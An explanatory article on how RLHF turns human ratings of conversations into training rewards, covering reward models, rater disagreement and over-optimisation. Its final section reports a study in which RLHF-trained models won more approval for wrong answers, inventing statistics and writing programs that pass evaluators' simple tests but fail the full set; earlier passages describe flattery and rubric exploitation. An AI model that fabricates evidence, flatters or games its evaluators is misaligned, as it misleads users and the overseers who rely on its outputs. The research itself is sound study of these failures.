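# Reliability of training feedback for open-ended dialogue

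## How feedback on conversations becomes a training reward

Conversational AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models, programs trained on a vast body of text to predict how a passage continues. After this training alone, a model converses poorly. It may well answer a question with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. Developers therefore train it further, in a stage called post-training, much of which relies on rewards. The model writes a reply, some procedure gives the reply a number called the reward signal, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely.

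Whether training on a reward makes a better assistant depends on what the reward measures. Developers want it to measure true quality, meaning how well a reply serves the person who asked, as judged by someone with full information and enough time. For some requests, a computer can check this directly. For advice, explanation or emotional support, there is no answer key, so the reward comes from people's opinions or from models that imitate those opinions.

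### Answers a program can check, and answers it cannot

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on these methods, contrasts tasks that code can check with tasks that require judgment. If a model is asked for the sum of all prime numbers below 20, a few lines of code can extract the final number from its reply, compare it with 77 and return a reward of 1 or 0. If it is asked for a function that computes Fibonacci numbers, the checker runs the function and tests whether it returns 55 for the tenth. Training on such rewards is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and it produced the "reasoning" models that appeared from late 2024. But if the model is asked to explain opportunity cost, someone has to weigh the explanation's clarity, accuracy, completeness and helpfulness, and two competent readers may weigh them differently.

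Advice on whether to leave a job is even harder to check. Its worth depends on the person's savings, their manager, what they want from the next ten years and what the labour market does after they resign. Even hindsight gives only a partial answer, since nobody sees how the other choice would have turned out. A single request can involve both checkable and uncheckable parts, though. If the reply states a notice period, anyone can look it up. Lambert gives the similar example of a poem in which every sentence must start with the letter g, where a program can check the first letters but not the quality of the poem.

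### From comparisons to a score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual way to get a reward where no checker exists. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and shifts towards those that earn reward. RLHF uses a model of human opinion to supply that reward. Later work copied the training recipe for InstructGPT, a model OpenAI described in 2022, before ChatGPT. According to Lambert, OpenAI first trained the model on roughly 10,000 example exchanges to teach it the question-and-answer format, then collected comparisons on 33,000 prompts, and then ran reinforcement learning on 31,000.

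A language model generates its words partly at random, so the same prompt produces a different reply each time. The developer can show two of these replies to a rater, a person hired to judge them, who marks the better one. Developers ask for comparisons because people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Much of the information about the replies' quality is lost in this process. Anthropic's early interface had raters show which reply they preferred and how strongly on an eight-point scale, but the training used only which reply they preferred. Both replies may also be wrong, since the rater only picks the better of the two.

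The resulting records, called preference data, serve to fit a reward model. This is usually a copy of the language model itself, altered so that it puts out a single number r for any prompt and reply. The link between those numbers and the raters' choices is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose the reward model gives reply A a score of 1.5 and reply B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1, so the formula gives a probability of 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 73%, that a rater picks A. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would also give 73%, because only the difference matters. To fit the reward model, the training algorithm computes a loss for each recorded choice, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that choice. Here the loss is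 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B. The algorithm then makes small changes to the model's parameters to reduce the total loss. If 73 raters in 100 prefer A, the total is lowest when the scores are about 1 apart.

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026), like much of the technical literature, describes r in this formula as a latent "true reward" behind human preferences. The term can mislead, because "true" here means the score that best accounts for what raters choose. If raters choose flattery, then flattery has a high true reward, whether or not it helps the person who receives it.

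A developer can use a reward model to improve the assistant in several ways. The simplest is best-of-n, which samples n replies to a prompt, scores them and keeps the one with the highest score. This filters the assistant's output without changing its parameters. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), used in many classic RLHF systems, changes the parameters in small, capped steps so that high-scoring replies become more probable. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the assistant directly on the comparisons. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a survey, cites studies in which PPO with an explicit reward model beat DPO when PPO was carefully tuned. The choice of method makes less difference to the reliability of the feedback than it might seem, because DPO also learns any biases in the comparisons.

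PPO-style training does not usually chase the score alone. It maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is the prompt, y the reply, π the assistant in training and π_ref the same assistant before this stage began. The KL term (for Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the assistant's distribution of replies has moved from where it started, and β sets the price of moving. A large β keeps the assistant close to its old self. A small one leaves it free to go wherever the reward model gives high marks.

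The standard setup also ends each episode after one reply. The assistant answers a prompt from a fixed collection, and the reward model scores the whole answer. The calculation doesn't include what the person would have written back or what they would have done the next week.

### Three quantities and the gaps between them

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) distinguishes three things that people loosely call the quality of a reply. The first is true quality, which the paper calls the oracle reward and which developers want to improve. Usually only experts without a time limit can establish it, which is too expensive for large-scale training. The second is the human judgement, which is what an individual person with a few minutes to spare says about the reply. The third is the learned score, an automatic imitation of that judgement, used because asking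 a person about every reply during training would be too expensive. The training algorithm optimises the learned score rather than true quality.

Wen and colleagues used a full set of tests to measure whether Python programs were correct, and had people judge the programs within ten minutes. In place of a learned score, they used a simple rule that approved any program that passed the two easiest tests. The rule correlated with the human verdicts at 0.59, nearly as closely as two humans correlated with each other (0.63). Actual correctness correlated with the human verdicts at only 0.49. So a score can predict a person's verdict about as well as another person's verdict does and still be a poor guide to whether the work is right. Nobody can compute the correlation between correctness and human verdicts for advice on leaving a job, because no test can show whether the advice is right.

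Errors can arise at every step. At the sampling step, the candidates may not include a good reply. Lambert reports that comparisons work best when the replies come from the model being trained or a closely related one, because each model family writes in its own style.

Human judgements differ from true quality partly because raters get tired and misread things, and partly because they have predictable biases. Wen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people approved flawed replies that were assertive, flattering or long, and Lambert adds that a reply's opening words can sway a rater disproportionately. The reward model's scores then differ from the human judgements, because the model is fitted to some tens of thousands of comparisons and has to extrapolate to every reply the assistant might write. It may be too simple to capture what raters respond to, or it may learn chance patterns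 in the sample.

Optimisation makes these problems worse because it searches for the replies with the highest scores, not typical ones. A reply can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, so the highest-scoring replies will tend to be overrated. Stronger optimisation increases this tendency.

### Why more raters do not remove a bias

Some of these errors are random, raising the rating as often as they lower it, and averaging reduces them. If single ratings have a standard deviation of s, the average of n independent ratings has a standard deviation of s/√n, so using four times as many raters halves the random error. Averaging does not reduce systematic errors, which shift ratings in the same direction every time.

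In an invented example, someone describes a business plan that will not cover its rent. A frank reply points this out and has a true quality of 0.6. A flattering reply praises the plan and has a true quality of 0.4. Raters judge quality accurately on average but add 0.3 for flattery, so their average ratings are 0.6 for the frank reply and 0.7 for the flattering one. Individual ratings vary around those averages with a standard deviation of 0.3. Collecting more ratings makes the wrong result more likely. The flattering reply scores higher about 59% of the time with one rating per reply, 88% with 25, and 99% with 100. Without the bias, 25 ratings per reply would favor the frank reply 99% of the time.

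The bonus for flattery can't be detected from the ratings alone. A hundred raters per reply produce a stable dataset, but a reward model that fits it perfectly also learns the bonus. To find the 0.3 bonus, someone has to compare the ratings with a measure that doesn't have the same bias, such as an expert's untimed verdict, a test of what the reader understood, or a rating the person gives after living with the consequences.

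The distinction also matters for choosing who should do the rating. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data are "high-noise, low-bias", while feedback from AI models is "low-noise, high-bias". A single human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, while one from an AI judge (a general language model prompted to grade replies) costs less than a cent. But as argued above, averaging many ratings reduces noise and leaves bias in place, so the AI judge's low price and consistency don't solve its bias problem. "Low-bias" must be meant relative to AI feedback, because Lambert's chapter on preference data lists verbosity, formatting and agreement with the user's stated beliefs among the things that distort human choices.

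### When the score becomes the target

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In RLHF, the measure is the learned score, and training makes it a target by design.

Suppose the assistant, before any training on the invented raters' scores, writes the flattering reply one time in ten and the frank one otherwise, and the reward model has learned the raters' averages exactly. With a single sample, the expected score is 0.61 and the expected quality is 0.58. The bias barely lowers quality, so an audit of ordinary replies might well miss it. Under best-of-n with n = 10, at least one flattering reply appears 65% of the time and always scores highest when it does, so the expected score rises to 0.67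 and quality drops to 0.47. With n = 50, a flattering reply is almost always among the samples, and the expected score reaches 0.70. The developer's chart would show improvement at every step, even though quality has fallen to 0.40.

The toy case is harsher than practice in one respect, because learned scores do track quality to some extent. Real training therefore tends to improve both the score and the quality at first, and to damage quality only later. Researchers call this damage over-optimisation and have measured its course in some detail (see "Errors in reward models and the tests for them"). Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised assistant gets higher scores on new prompts as well as old ones, but the score is an imperfect measure of quality. Wen and colleagues mention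 an earlier case in which a model trained on upvotes from StackExchange, a question-and-answer site, learned to write longer replies of lower quality.

Lambert calls over-optimisation unavoidable wherever a learned model supplies the reward. That seems right if optimisation continues without limit, but it leaves open how soon the problem starts, and the KL penalty is meant to keep training short of that point. Many developers have dropped the penalty altogether in long training runs on mathematics and code, because a checker that compares an answer with a known correct one offers much less to exploit than a learned reward model does.

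### Three ways for a rating to miss

Feedback on a conversation can fail to reflect quality even when the rater is careful and honest, because the effects of a reply often come after the rating. Someone who asks whether to resign from their job, for example, might rate the reply immediately but learn only six months later whether resigning was wise. Reading the reply more closely would not help them rate it, because the outcome hasn't happened yet. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, note that most preference datasets record short-term preferences, so training on them may not serve people's long-term interests.

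A request can also be ambiguous. Lambert imagines someone who writes that they have to give a presentation tomorrow and are panicking. One reply briskly tells them to practise their slides and get some sleep, while another starts by saying that this sounds stressful. Which is better depends on whether the person wanted advice or sympathy, and a hired rater has to guess. The person who wrote the prompt knows what they meant and could rate the replies instead. However, Lambert reports a concern, which he credits to John Schulman, lead author of the PPO paper, that people who rate replies to their own prompts may reward the ones that agree with them.

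The remaining possibility is that the reply itself misled the evaluator. It sounded confident, cited something that looked like evidence, and had an error where a reader with three minutes would not check. Extra time and expertise do help in this case. But it is also the one case that training could make worse, since an assistant rewarded for convincing people can earn more reward by becoming more accurate or just more persuasive. Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary RLHF makes this problem worse.

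### What developers report using

Few large developers now describe training on a single score. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post about a GPT-4o update that the company withdrew because it flattered users, describes reinforcement learning on signals from various sources. The company tries to capture, among other things, whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its Model Spec (its published statement of how its models should behave) and whether users like them. The technical report *GLM-5* (2026), on a large open-weight model, lists "emotional intelligence" as a training goal alongside correctness and task-specific quality. Its developers combine fixed rules, reward models that score outcomes, and generative reward models, which are language models acting as judges. They also add replies by human experts as examples of style, so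 that the assistant does not learn only from machine-written text.

Preference comparisons still seem to be the main source of reward for dialogue. *StepAudio 2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a speech model whose primary reward comes from these comparisons, with added scores from rubrics (written lists of criteria) for qualities such as coherence across turns and faithfulness to what the user said earlier. Sharma and colleagues, two of the four at Anthropic, likewise describe human feedback as still central, although post-training now often includes synthetic data that developers generate from a written specification or constitution. Rubrics are also spreading to tasks without an answer key. Developers can read a rubric's criteria, which they can't do with a bare score, but *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) points out that a rubric used as a reward is still a proxy that a model can learn to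 exploit.

People outside the companies mostly don't know how much each signal counts. OpenAI writes that the relative weighting of the signals shapes the final behaviour, but doesn't give the weights. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with its full human preference data and an account of how its developers collected them.

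## Raters who disagree about the better reply

Public preference datasets usually give one verdict for each pair of replies, even when several people judged the pair. The verdict is often a majority vote, which hides how close the vote was. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual judgements behind two of these datasets and examined why people had disagreed.

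In MultiPref, four raters compared each of about 10,000 pairs of replies. They could call a tie, or mark one reply as slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored each reply in about 12,000 pairs for helpfulness, from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues treated a one-point difference between a rater's scores as a slight preference and a larger one as significant. They counted a pair as disputed if raters disagreed about which reply was better and at least one had a significant preference. By this definition, raters disputed 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, some raters significantly preferred one reply and others significantly preferred the other. The original public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out pairs with high disagreement, which makes the raters appear to agree more than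 they did.

### What the raters disagreed about

Zhang and colleagues read samples of the disputed pairs and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories, which they grouped into four classes. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Class | Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Unclear what the user wanted | 20% | 22% |
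| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | A mistake in a reply | 14% | 24% |

Length was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. For example, when someone asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one reply had 356 words and the other had 53, and raters disagreed about which they preferred. Raters also disagreed when a reply contained a mistake that some of them missed or thought unimportant, which is the category closest to carelessness. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than rater error.

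That conclusion is probably too strong for the method. Any two replies differ in length or format, so even if a rater had clicked at random, someone reading the pair afterwards could find a difference in style to explain the split. The samples were also small: the authors built the categories from 100 pairs per dataset, then three of them labeled 50 more from each, with only moderate agreement. The table shows that most disputed pairs gave people something reasonable to disagree about, but it can't show how many raters had a settled view.

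### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. This raw agreement can look high when one answer is much more common than the other, because the raters would often coincide by luck. Cohen's kappa, which James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to these statistics, lists among the most widely used corrections, is

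κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

where P_o is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement expected if each rater kept their own mix of answers but gave them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. In these invented cases, two raters judge 100 items.

| Question | Both give the first answer | Both give the second | They differ | Raw agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
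|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is reply A or reply B better? | 40 | 40 | 20 | 80% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Is this reply safe, yes or no? | 78 | 2 | 20 | 80% | 79% | 0.05 |

If the 20 differences on the safety question divide evenly, each rater says yes 88 times. Two people answering at random at that rate would agree about 79% of the time (77.4% both yes and 1.4% both no), so 80% agreement is hardly better than chance. Real data show the same effect. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), four AI judges labelled whether legal answers were faithful to their sources, with a raw agreement of 84.3%. Chance alone would give 74.7%, and kappa (in a version for more than two raters) was 0.379.

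Chance agreement on pairwise preferences is usually near 50%, and kappas are modest. Zhang and colleagues report 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, using a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts compared each pair of long research reports. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, for a kappa of 0.412. Kappa was higher for law and regulation (0.503) than for daily life (0.371) or the arts (0.348).

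The rate at which experts agree with each other doesn't limit how well a model trained on these labels can predict them, although the same work treats 71.4% as a practical upper bound. If experts split 83 to 17 on every pair of replies, two experts would agree about 71% of the time, but a model that always gave the majority's answer would match a randomly chosen expert 83% of the time.

High agreement doesn't show that the raters are right. James distinguishes reliability (whether raters apply a standard consistently) from validity (whether the standard captures what it should). Raters who all reward flattery equally will agree with one another, and raters told to prefer the longer reply could reach a kappa of 1. James also notes that tight deadlines push people towards superficial judgements, which can raise agreement for the wrong reason. In the programming study by Wen and colleagues,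 people's verdicts were closer to one another than to the correct verdicts.

### Whether raters repeat their own choices

Asking a rater the same question twice gives some idea of whether they had a preference at all, but few datasets include repeat ratings. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test in which participants compared two replies to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, one written with access to notes about them and one without. Ten people returned after three days and judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same reply in 51 of the pairs (68.0%). Agreement was 73.9% when they had first called one reply much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better.

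A person who would pick one reply 80% of the time repeats their choice 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Two people with that same preference would also agree 68% of the time. So the research-report experts could in principle disagree without any lasting difference between them. A result from ten people doing another task can't show that this happened, but it is a reason not to assume that every split vote reflects different tastes.

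Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched two existing datasets for cases where one person rated very similar material more than once. They called two ratings inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. Ratings were inconsistent in 19.9% of the cases in PRISM, which has ratings of chatbot replies, and in 35.7% of those in PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is. One rater scored the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

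In 44 of the inconsistent PRISM cases, the prompt and the reply were identical. Ghafouri and colleagues judged 25 of these to be "non-attitudes", a term from survey research for answers people give because someone asked, without holding an opinion. They classed another 14 as preferences formed on the spot. For example, one rater scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 once and 54 another time, perhaps because it seemed balanced in one case and evasive in the other. These counts cover only inconsistent ratings, so we can't tell from them how common non-attitudes are overall.

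In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), fifty raters chose between replies and then explained some of their choices. In four of each rater's 20 trials, the explanation page showed the rejected reply as the one they had picked. Raters objected to only 9% of the 200 swaps, and some praised details of the reply they had turned down. They probably noticed more swaps than they objected to, since 40% of participants showed some awareness of them. Defending the wrong reply also doesn't prove that the original choice was arbitrary. The clearer finding is that these raters matched the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, when coin tosses would have matched about half.

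### What one score does with a split vote

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between two replies' scores is ln(P / (1 − P)), where P is the share of choices that go to the first. If 60% of choices go to reply A, the gap is ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. This could happen because everyone mildly prefers A and picks it six times in ten, or because 60% of people strongly favour A and 40% strongly oppose it. Either way, the reward model learns a gap of 0.41 and two randomly chosen raters agree 52% of the time, so agreement statistics can't distinguish the two cases. Repeated ratings of the same pair could, because people with a mild preference would repeat their own choice only 52% of the time, while people with a strong preference would almost always repeat it.

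The reward models that Zhang and colleagues trained often gave two replies very different scores even when raters disagreed about which was better. One model, trained to predict HelpSteer2's combined scores, put the two replies 1.57 points apart on average when raters agreed on the better one, 1.22 when they disagreed, 1.34 when they disagreed sharply, and 0.86 when most called a tie. Replies that divide raters may differ a lot, in length for example, and a model that has learned the average preference for length would then score them far apart.

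Reward models trained on every rater's label instead of the majority label still failed to identify sharply disputed pairs. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a small gap between the two replies' scores could identify these pairs, and their Bradley-Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5. An AI judge named a winner about as often in MultiPref's disputed pairs (73.8%) as in those where people agreed (73.1%).

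Four raters can't distinguish a 60/40 split from an 80/20 one with any confidence. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 25 labels per item, on replies to 50 open-ended requests drawn from real chatbot conversations. People rated 15 replies to each request from 1 to 5 and compared 10 pairs. The authors measured disagreement by Shannon entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the 25 labels that fell on option i. Entropy is 0 if everyone picks the same option, about 1 if they divide evenly between two, and 2 if they spread evenly over four. Most pairs came out towards the high end.

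Jiang and colleagues then compared the average human ratings with scores from six reward models and four AI judges. The correlations dropped among replies that people rated about equally good and among those with the most disagreement. Any imperfect evaluator would show part of this drop. If average ratings vary across replies with a standard deviation of 0.6, and an evaluator reproduces them with independent errors of the same size, the correlation is 0.71. Among replies whose averages vary by only 0.2, the same errors lower the correlation to 0.32. Replies with the most disagreement also have similar averages, because ratings spread evenly over a scale always average near its middle. So the evaluators may not make larger errors on these replies, but their scores are still a poor guide to choosing among them. This matters for training, which often compares several replies of similar quality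 from one model.

If a reward model consistently scores one of several equally good replies higher, training will make the others rarer. Jiang and colleagues had 25 language models each write 50 metaphors about time, and the metaphors formed two main clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. They didn't trace this sameness to reward models, and overlapping training data could also explain it.

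### When the majority's favourite loses

With three replies, disagreement can also change which one gets the highest score. Suppose 60% of raters rank them A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Each row below gives the share of raters who prefer one reply to each of the other two.

| Reply | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
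| C | 0.4 | 0.0 | – | 0.4 |

A majority of raters prefers A to each of its rivals, but B has the most wins summed over all its rivals. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks replies by this total. Divided by a constant, the total is the Borda count, named after an old voting rule. The model ranks replies this way because fitting it adjusts each reply's score until its total predicted wins match its total actual wins. Here the fitted scores are about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C, so the model predicts that 42% of raters prefer A to B, when 60% actually do. B scores higher than A because every rater preferred B to C. If the developer had left C out of the comparisons, A would have scored higher than B.

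The proof assumes unlimited data, raters who compare every pair equally often, and a model that can give any reply any score. Real training meets none of these conditions exactly. The survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) adds that an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas replies can vary in endless small ways and the assistant changes while its developers collect data.

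Choosing B isn't obviously a mistake, since nobody ranks it last, while 40% of raters rank A last. Comparisons also don't record how much people care, which seems to me the more serious problem, and it appears even with only two options. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions assistant whose users say whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users are well off and lose 1 unit each because the information annoys them, while the others gain 20 units each. Showing it brings an average gain of 3.2 units per user but loses the vote 80 to 20. Siththaranjan and colleagues call income "hidden context" because it affects people's choices but the reward model never receives it. They also prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, however many there are.

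### Noise to remove or information to keep

Much engineering work treats minority labels as mistakes. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) describes preference data as a mixture of valid signals and errors that reward models memorise. If the errors are random, moderate numbers of them do little harm. If raters click the wrong button in 10% of comparisons, a true 60% preference for A shows up as 58%, and the score gap shrinks from 0.41 to 0.32, but A stays ahead. When Wu swapped 10% of the labels in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset at random, a reward model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. But the harm also depends on which pairs are mislabelled. Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the narrowest score gaps, where people are least consistent, nearly destroyed the signal, while swapping those on the 30% with the widest gaps left it largely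 intact.

Some older language research treats disagreement between raters as a finding in itself. From this work, *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) cites Aroyo and Welty, who argued that subjective questions have no single true label, and Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, who found stable, coherent disagreement even about whether one sentence follows from another. The paper also lists emotional support among the subjects where disagreement is normal. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues that in RLHF, the way developers pool judgements determines which reasonable interpretations reach the reward model.

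Each approach can go wrong. In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent raters gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the others. Removing the inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts, so cleaning the data this way would also have made it stricter. But treating every rating as a valid perspective means keeping all three scores for "Hi there". I think it makes sense to have some raters repeat some judgements before deciding what a disagreement means. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that even a small set of repeated items would help, though they leave open how much repetition is enough and whether filtering on the results makes a better reward model.

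Reward models can also predict a spread of scores for each reply instead of a single number. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on HH-RLHF, where some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful reply above the safe one on 25.1% of jailbreak prompts, which are requests designed to trick an assistant into harmful answers. Their model did so on 13.4% when it ranked replies by a very low point in their predicted spreads, with little loss of accuracy on helpfulness. Without this cautious rule the rate was 32.1%, so the gain came from the rule and not from predicting a spread alone. The rule makes sense for dangerous requests, but in a dispute about style it could let a few people who hate a reply veto it.

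Zhang and colleagues trained their own version on all the individual labels. It picked the preferred reply as accurately as an ordinary model and was better at spotting disputes, scoring 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2, where guessing scores 0.5. These scores are still too low for it to identify most disputed pairs reliably. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) also predicts a distribution, but it is meant to model disagreement about how good each reply is among raters who agree on the order. It filters out labels that it classes as logical errors.

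Another option is to give groups of like-minded raters separate models. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) clusters raters by how much they agree with each other, for subjective tasks such as detecting hate speech. Real groups are hard to find in sparse data. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) points out that in a dataset with three raters per post, a 2–1 split could reflect a different threshold for offence or one person misreading the post. Even with the right groups, the assistant would have to work out which one a new user belongs to.

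Personalisation avoids that step by learning about each user directly. But people don't always prefer more personal replies. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants preferred the reply that drew on their notes in 38.7% of comparisons and the reply written without them in 41.9%, with the rest ties. When the prompt pushed the assistant to use the notes wherever possible, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%. A model of one person's tastes would also learn a liking for flattery as readily as it would learn a preference for short answers.

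Clearer instructions help when raters mean different things by the same word. Ghafouri and colleagues note that "helpful" might mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. *Play Favorites* (2025) used in-house raters trained on written guidelines, and all three raters of an item agreed 81% of the time. Their labels matched those of a more expert team 91% of the time on average, but that team had trained on the same guidelines. The match shows that the raters understood the instructions, but not whether the instructions describe what users need. Where people hold different values, detailed instructions replace the raters' judgement with the developer's.

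None of these remedies deals with the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues attribute to errors in a reply. If three of four raters overlook a mistake, a majority vote rewards it, and predicting the spread of ratings treats the disagreement as a matter of taste. Someone has to check the reply against the facts to find out that the fourth rater was right.

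## Whether training teaches models to mislead their raters

Wen and colleagues ran this kind of check on two tasks with known answers, before and after training a model with RLHF. At the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, they reported that evaluators approved more of the trained model's answers even though the answers had hardly improved. A second group, which had planned to build on the work, then found serious faults in how the training was set up.

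### Questions with hidden answers

To test whether training teaches models to mislead their raters, experimenters choose a task with a known correct answer, keep that answer out of the training reward, and ask people to judge the model's output without seeing it. They then compare those judgments with the correct answer. If approval has risen and correctness hasn't, something other than correctness is persuading people. Advice and emotional support have no such answers to check against, so experimenters use checkable tasks as stand-ins. This assumes that whatever misleads a hurried person judging an answer about a short story could also mislead them when judging advice about a job offer.

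Wen and colleagues used QuALITY for the reading task, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (word pieces). Three to five people without a time limit had determined the correct answer to each question. Wen and colleagues kept that answer and the most tempting wrong one, and had the model pick one and argue for it. For the programming task, they used APPS, a set of algorithm problems with an average of 34 tests each, and counted a program as correct only if it passed them all.

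The experiments used PPO to train two small models of about 7 billion parameters each, Llama 2 for reading and DeepSeek Coder for programming. The reading task had two alternative reward models. The "task-specific" one learned to imitate people's verdicts on arguments about QuALITY questions, taken from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), an earlier study of persuasion by language models. The "general" one learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter a prompt and choose the better of two models' replies. For programming, the reward came from a rule that approved any program that passed the two easiest tests.

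People then judged outputs on 250 questions per task, without knowing whether an output came from before or after training. The 35 reading evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Wen and colleagues had hired 45 people for the reading task and 20 for the programming task, then dropped the careless or inaccurate ones after a trial round. They also paid more for accurate work, with $3 for a correct reading verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. These evaluators were probably more careful than many raters. But most adults would need about 15 minutes to read 5,000 tokens, so the reading evaluators could check only parts of a passage in three minutes.

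### More approval, and nearly all of it for wrong answers

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. The false positive rate below is the share of wrong outputs that people approved, on questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Setting | Rise in approval | Evaluator error, before → after | False positive rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
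| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

A higher false positive rate could just mean that people became more lenient with everything, right or wrong. The other two columns help to rule this out. Each extra approval of a wrong output adds an error, and each extra approval of a right output removes one. So if correctness stays fixed,

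rise in approval = ΔW + ΔR

rise in error = ΔW − ΔR

where ΔW is the rise in approved wrong outputs and ΔR the rise in approved right ones, both as a share of all outputs. For programming, approval rose by 14.3 points and error by 14.4, which makes ΔW about 14.4 and ΔR about zero. In other words, practically all the extra approvals went to wrong programs. With the general reward model, ΔW is 8.4 and ΔR is 1.0. With the task-specific one, ΔW is 10.8 and ΔR is −4.8, so people approved fewer right answers than before. These are rough estimates, since correctness did move a little.

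Error rates rose for 71% of the evaluators in the task-specific setting, 76% in the general one and 90% in programming, so a few gullible evaluators can't explain the result. The programming result is based on only ten people, though, and its p-value of 0.049 is just below the usual threshold of 0.05. Evaluators didn't put in less effort after the model was trained. They used the full three minutes on reading questions both before and after its training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540).

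In an appendix, Wen and colleagues repeated the training with correctness as the reward and had people judge the outputs on 160 of the questions. This time correctness rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate went up much less than before. In the reading task, the reward depended only on the chosen answer, so training didn't encourage better arguments, and unconvinced evaluators often marked "unsure". For programs, evaluators became more confident and their confidence matched the facts better. So PPO alone doesn't produce outputs that mislead people as much as before, and the effect depended on what the reward measured.

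### How wrong outputs won approval

The reading models invented evidence both before and after training, but the trained ones did it more convincingly. One trained model supported its answer to a question about the effects of open-access publishing with economic statistics that Wen and colleagues describe as fabricated. The evaluator agreed with the answer, citing the statistics. Trained models also argued more consistently. An untrained model might start by defending answer A and finish by defending B, which evaluators noticed.

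On one programming problem, the untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set of tests but failed the first one the evaluator wrote. The trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the full set but passed every test the evaluator wrote. The trained model's incorrect programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Evaluators who couldn't follow the code ran a few simple tests instead, and training had rewarded the model for passing that kind of test.

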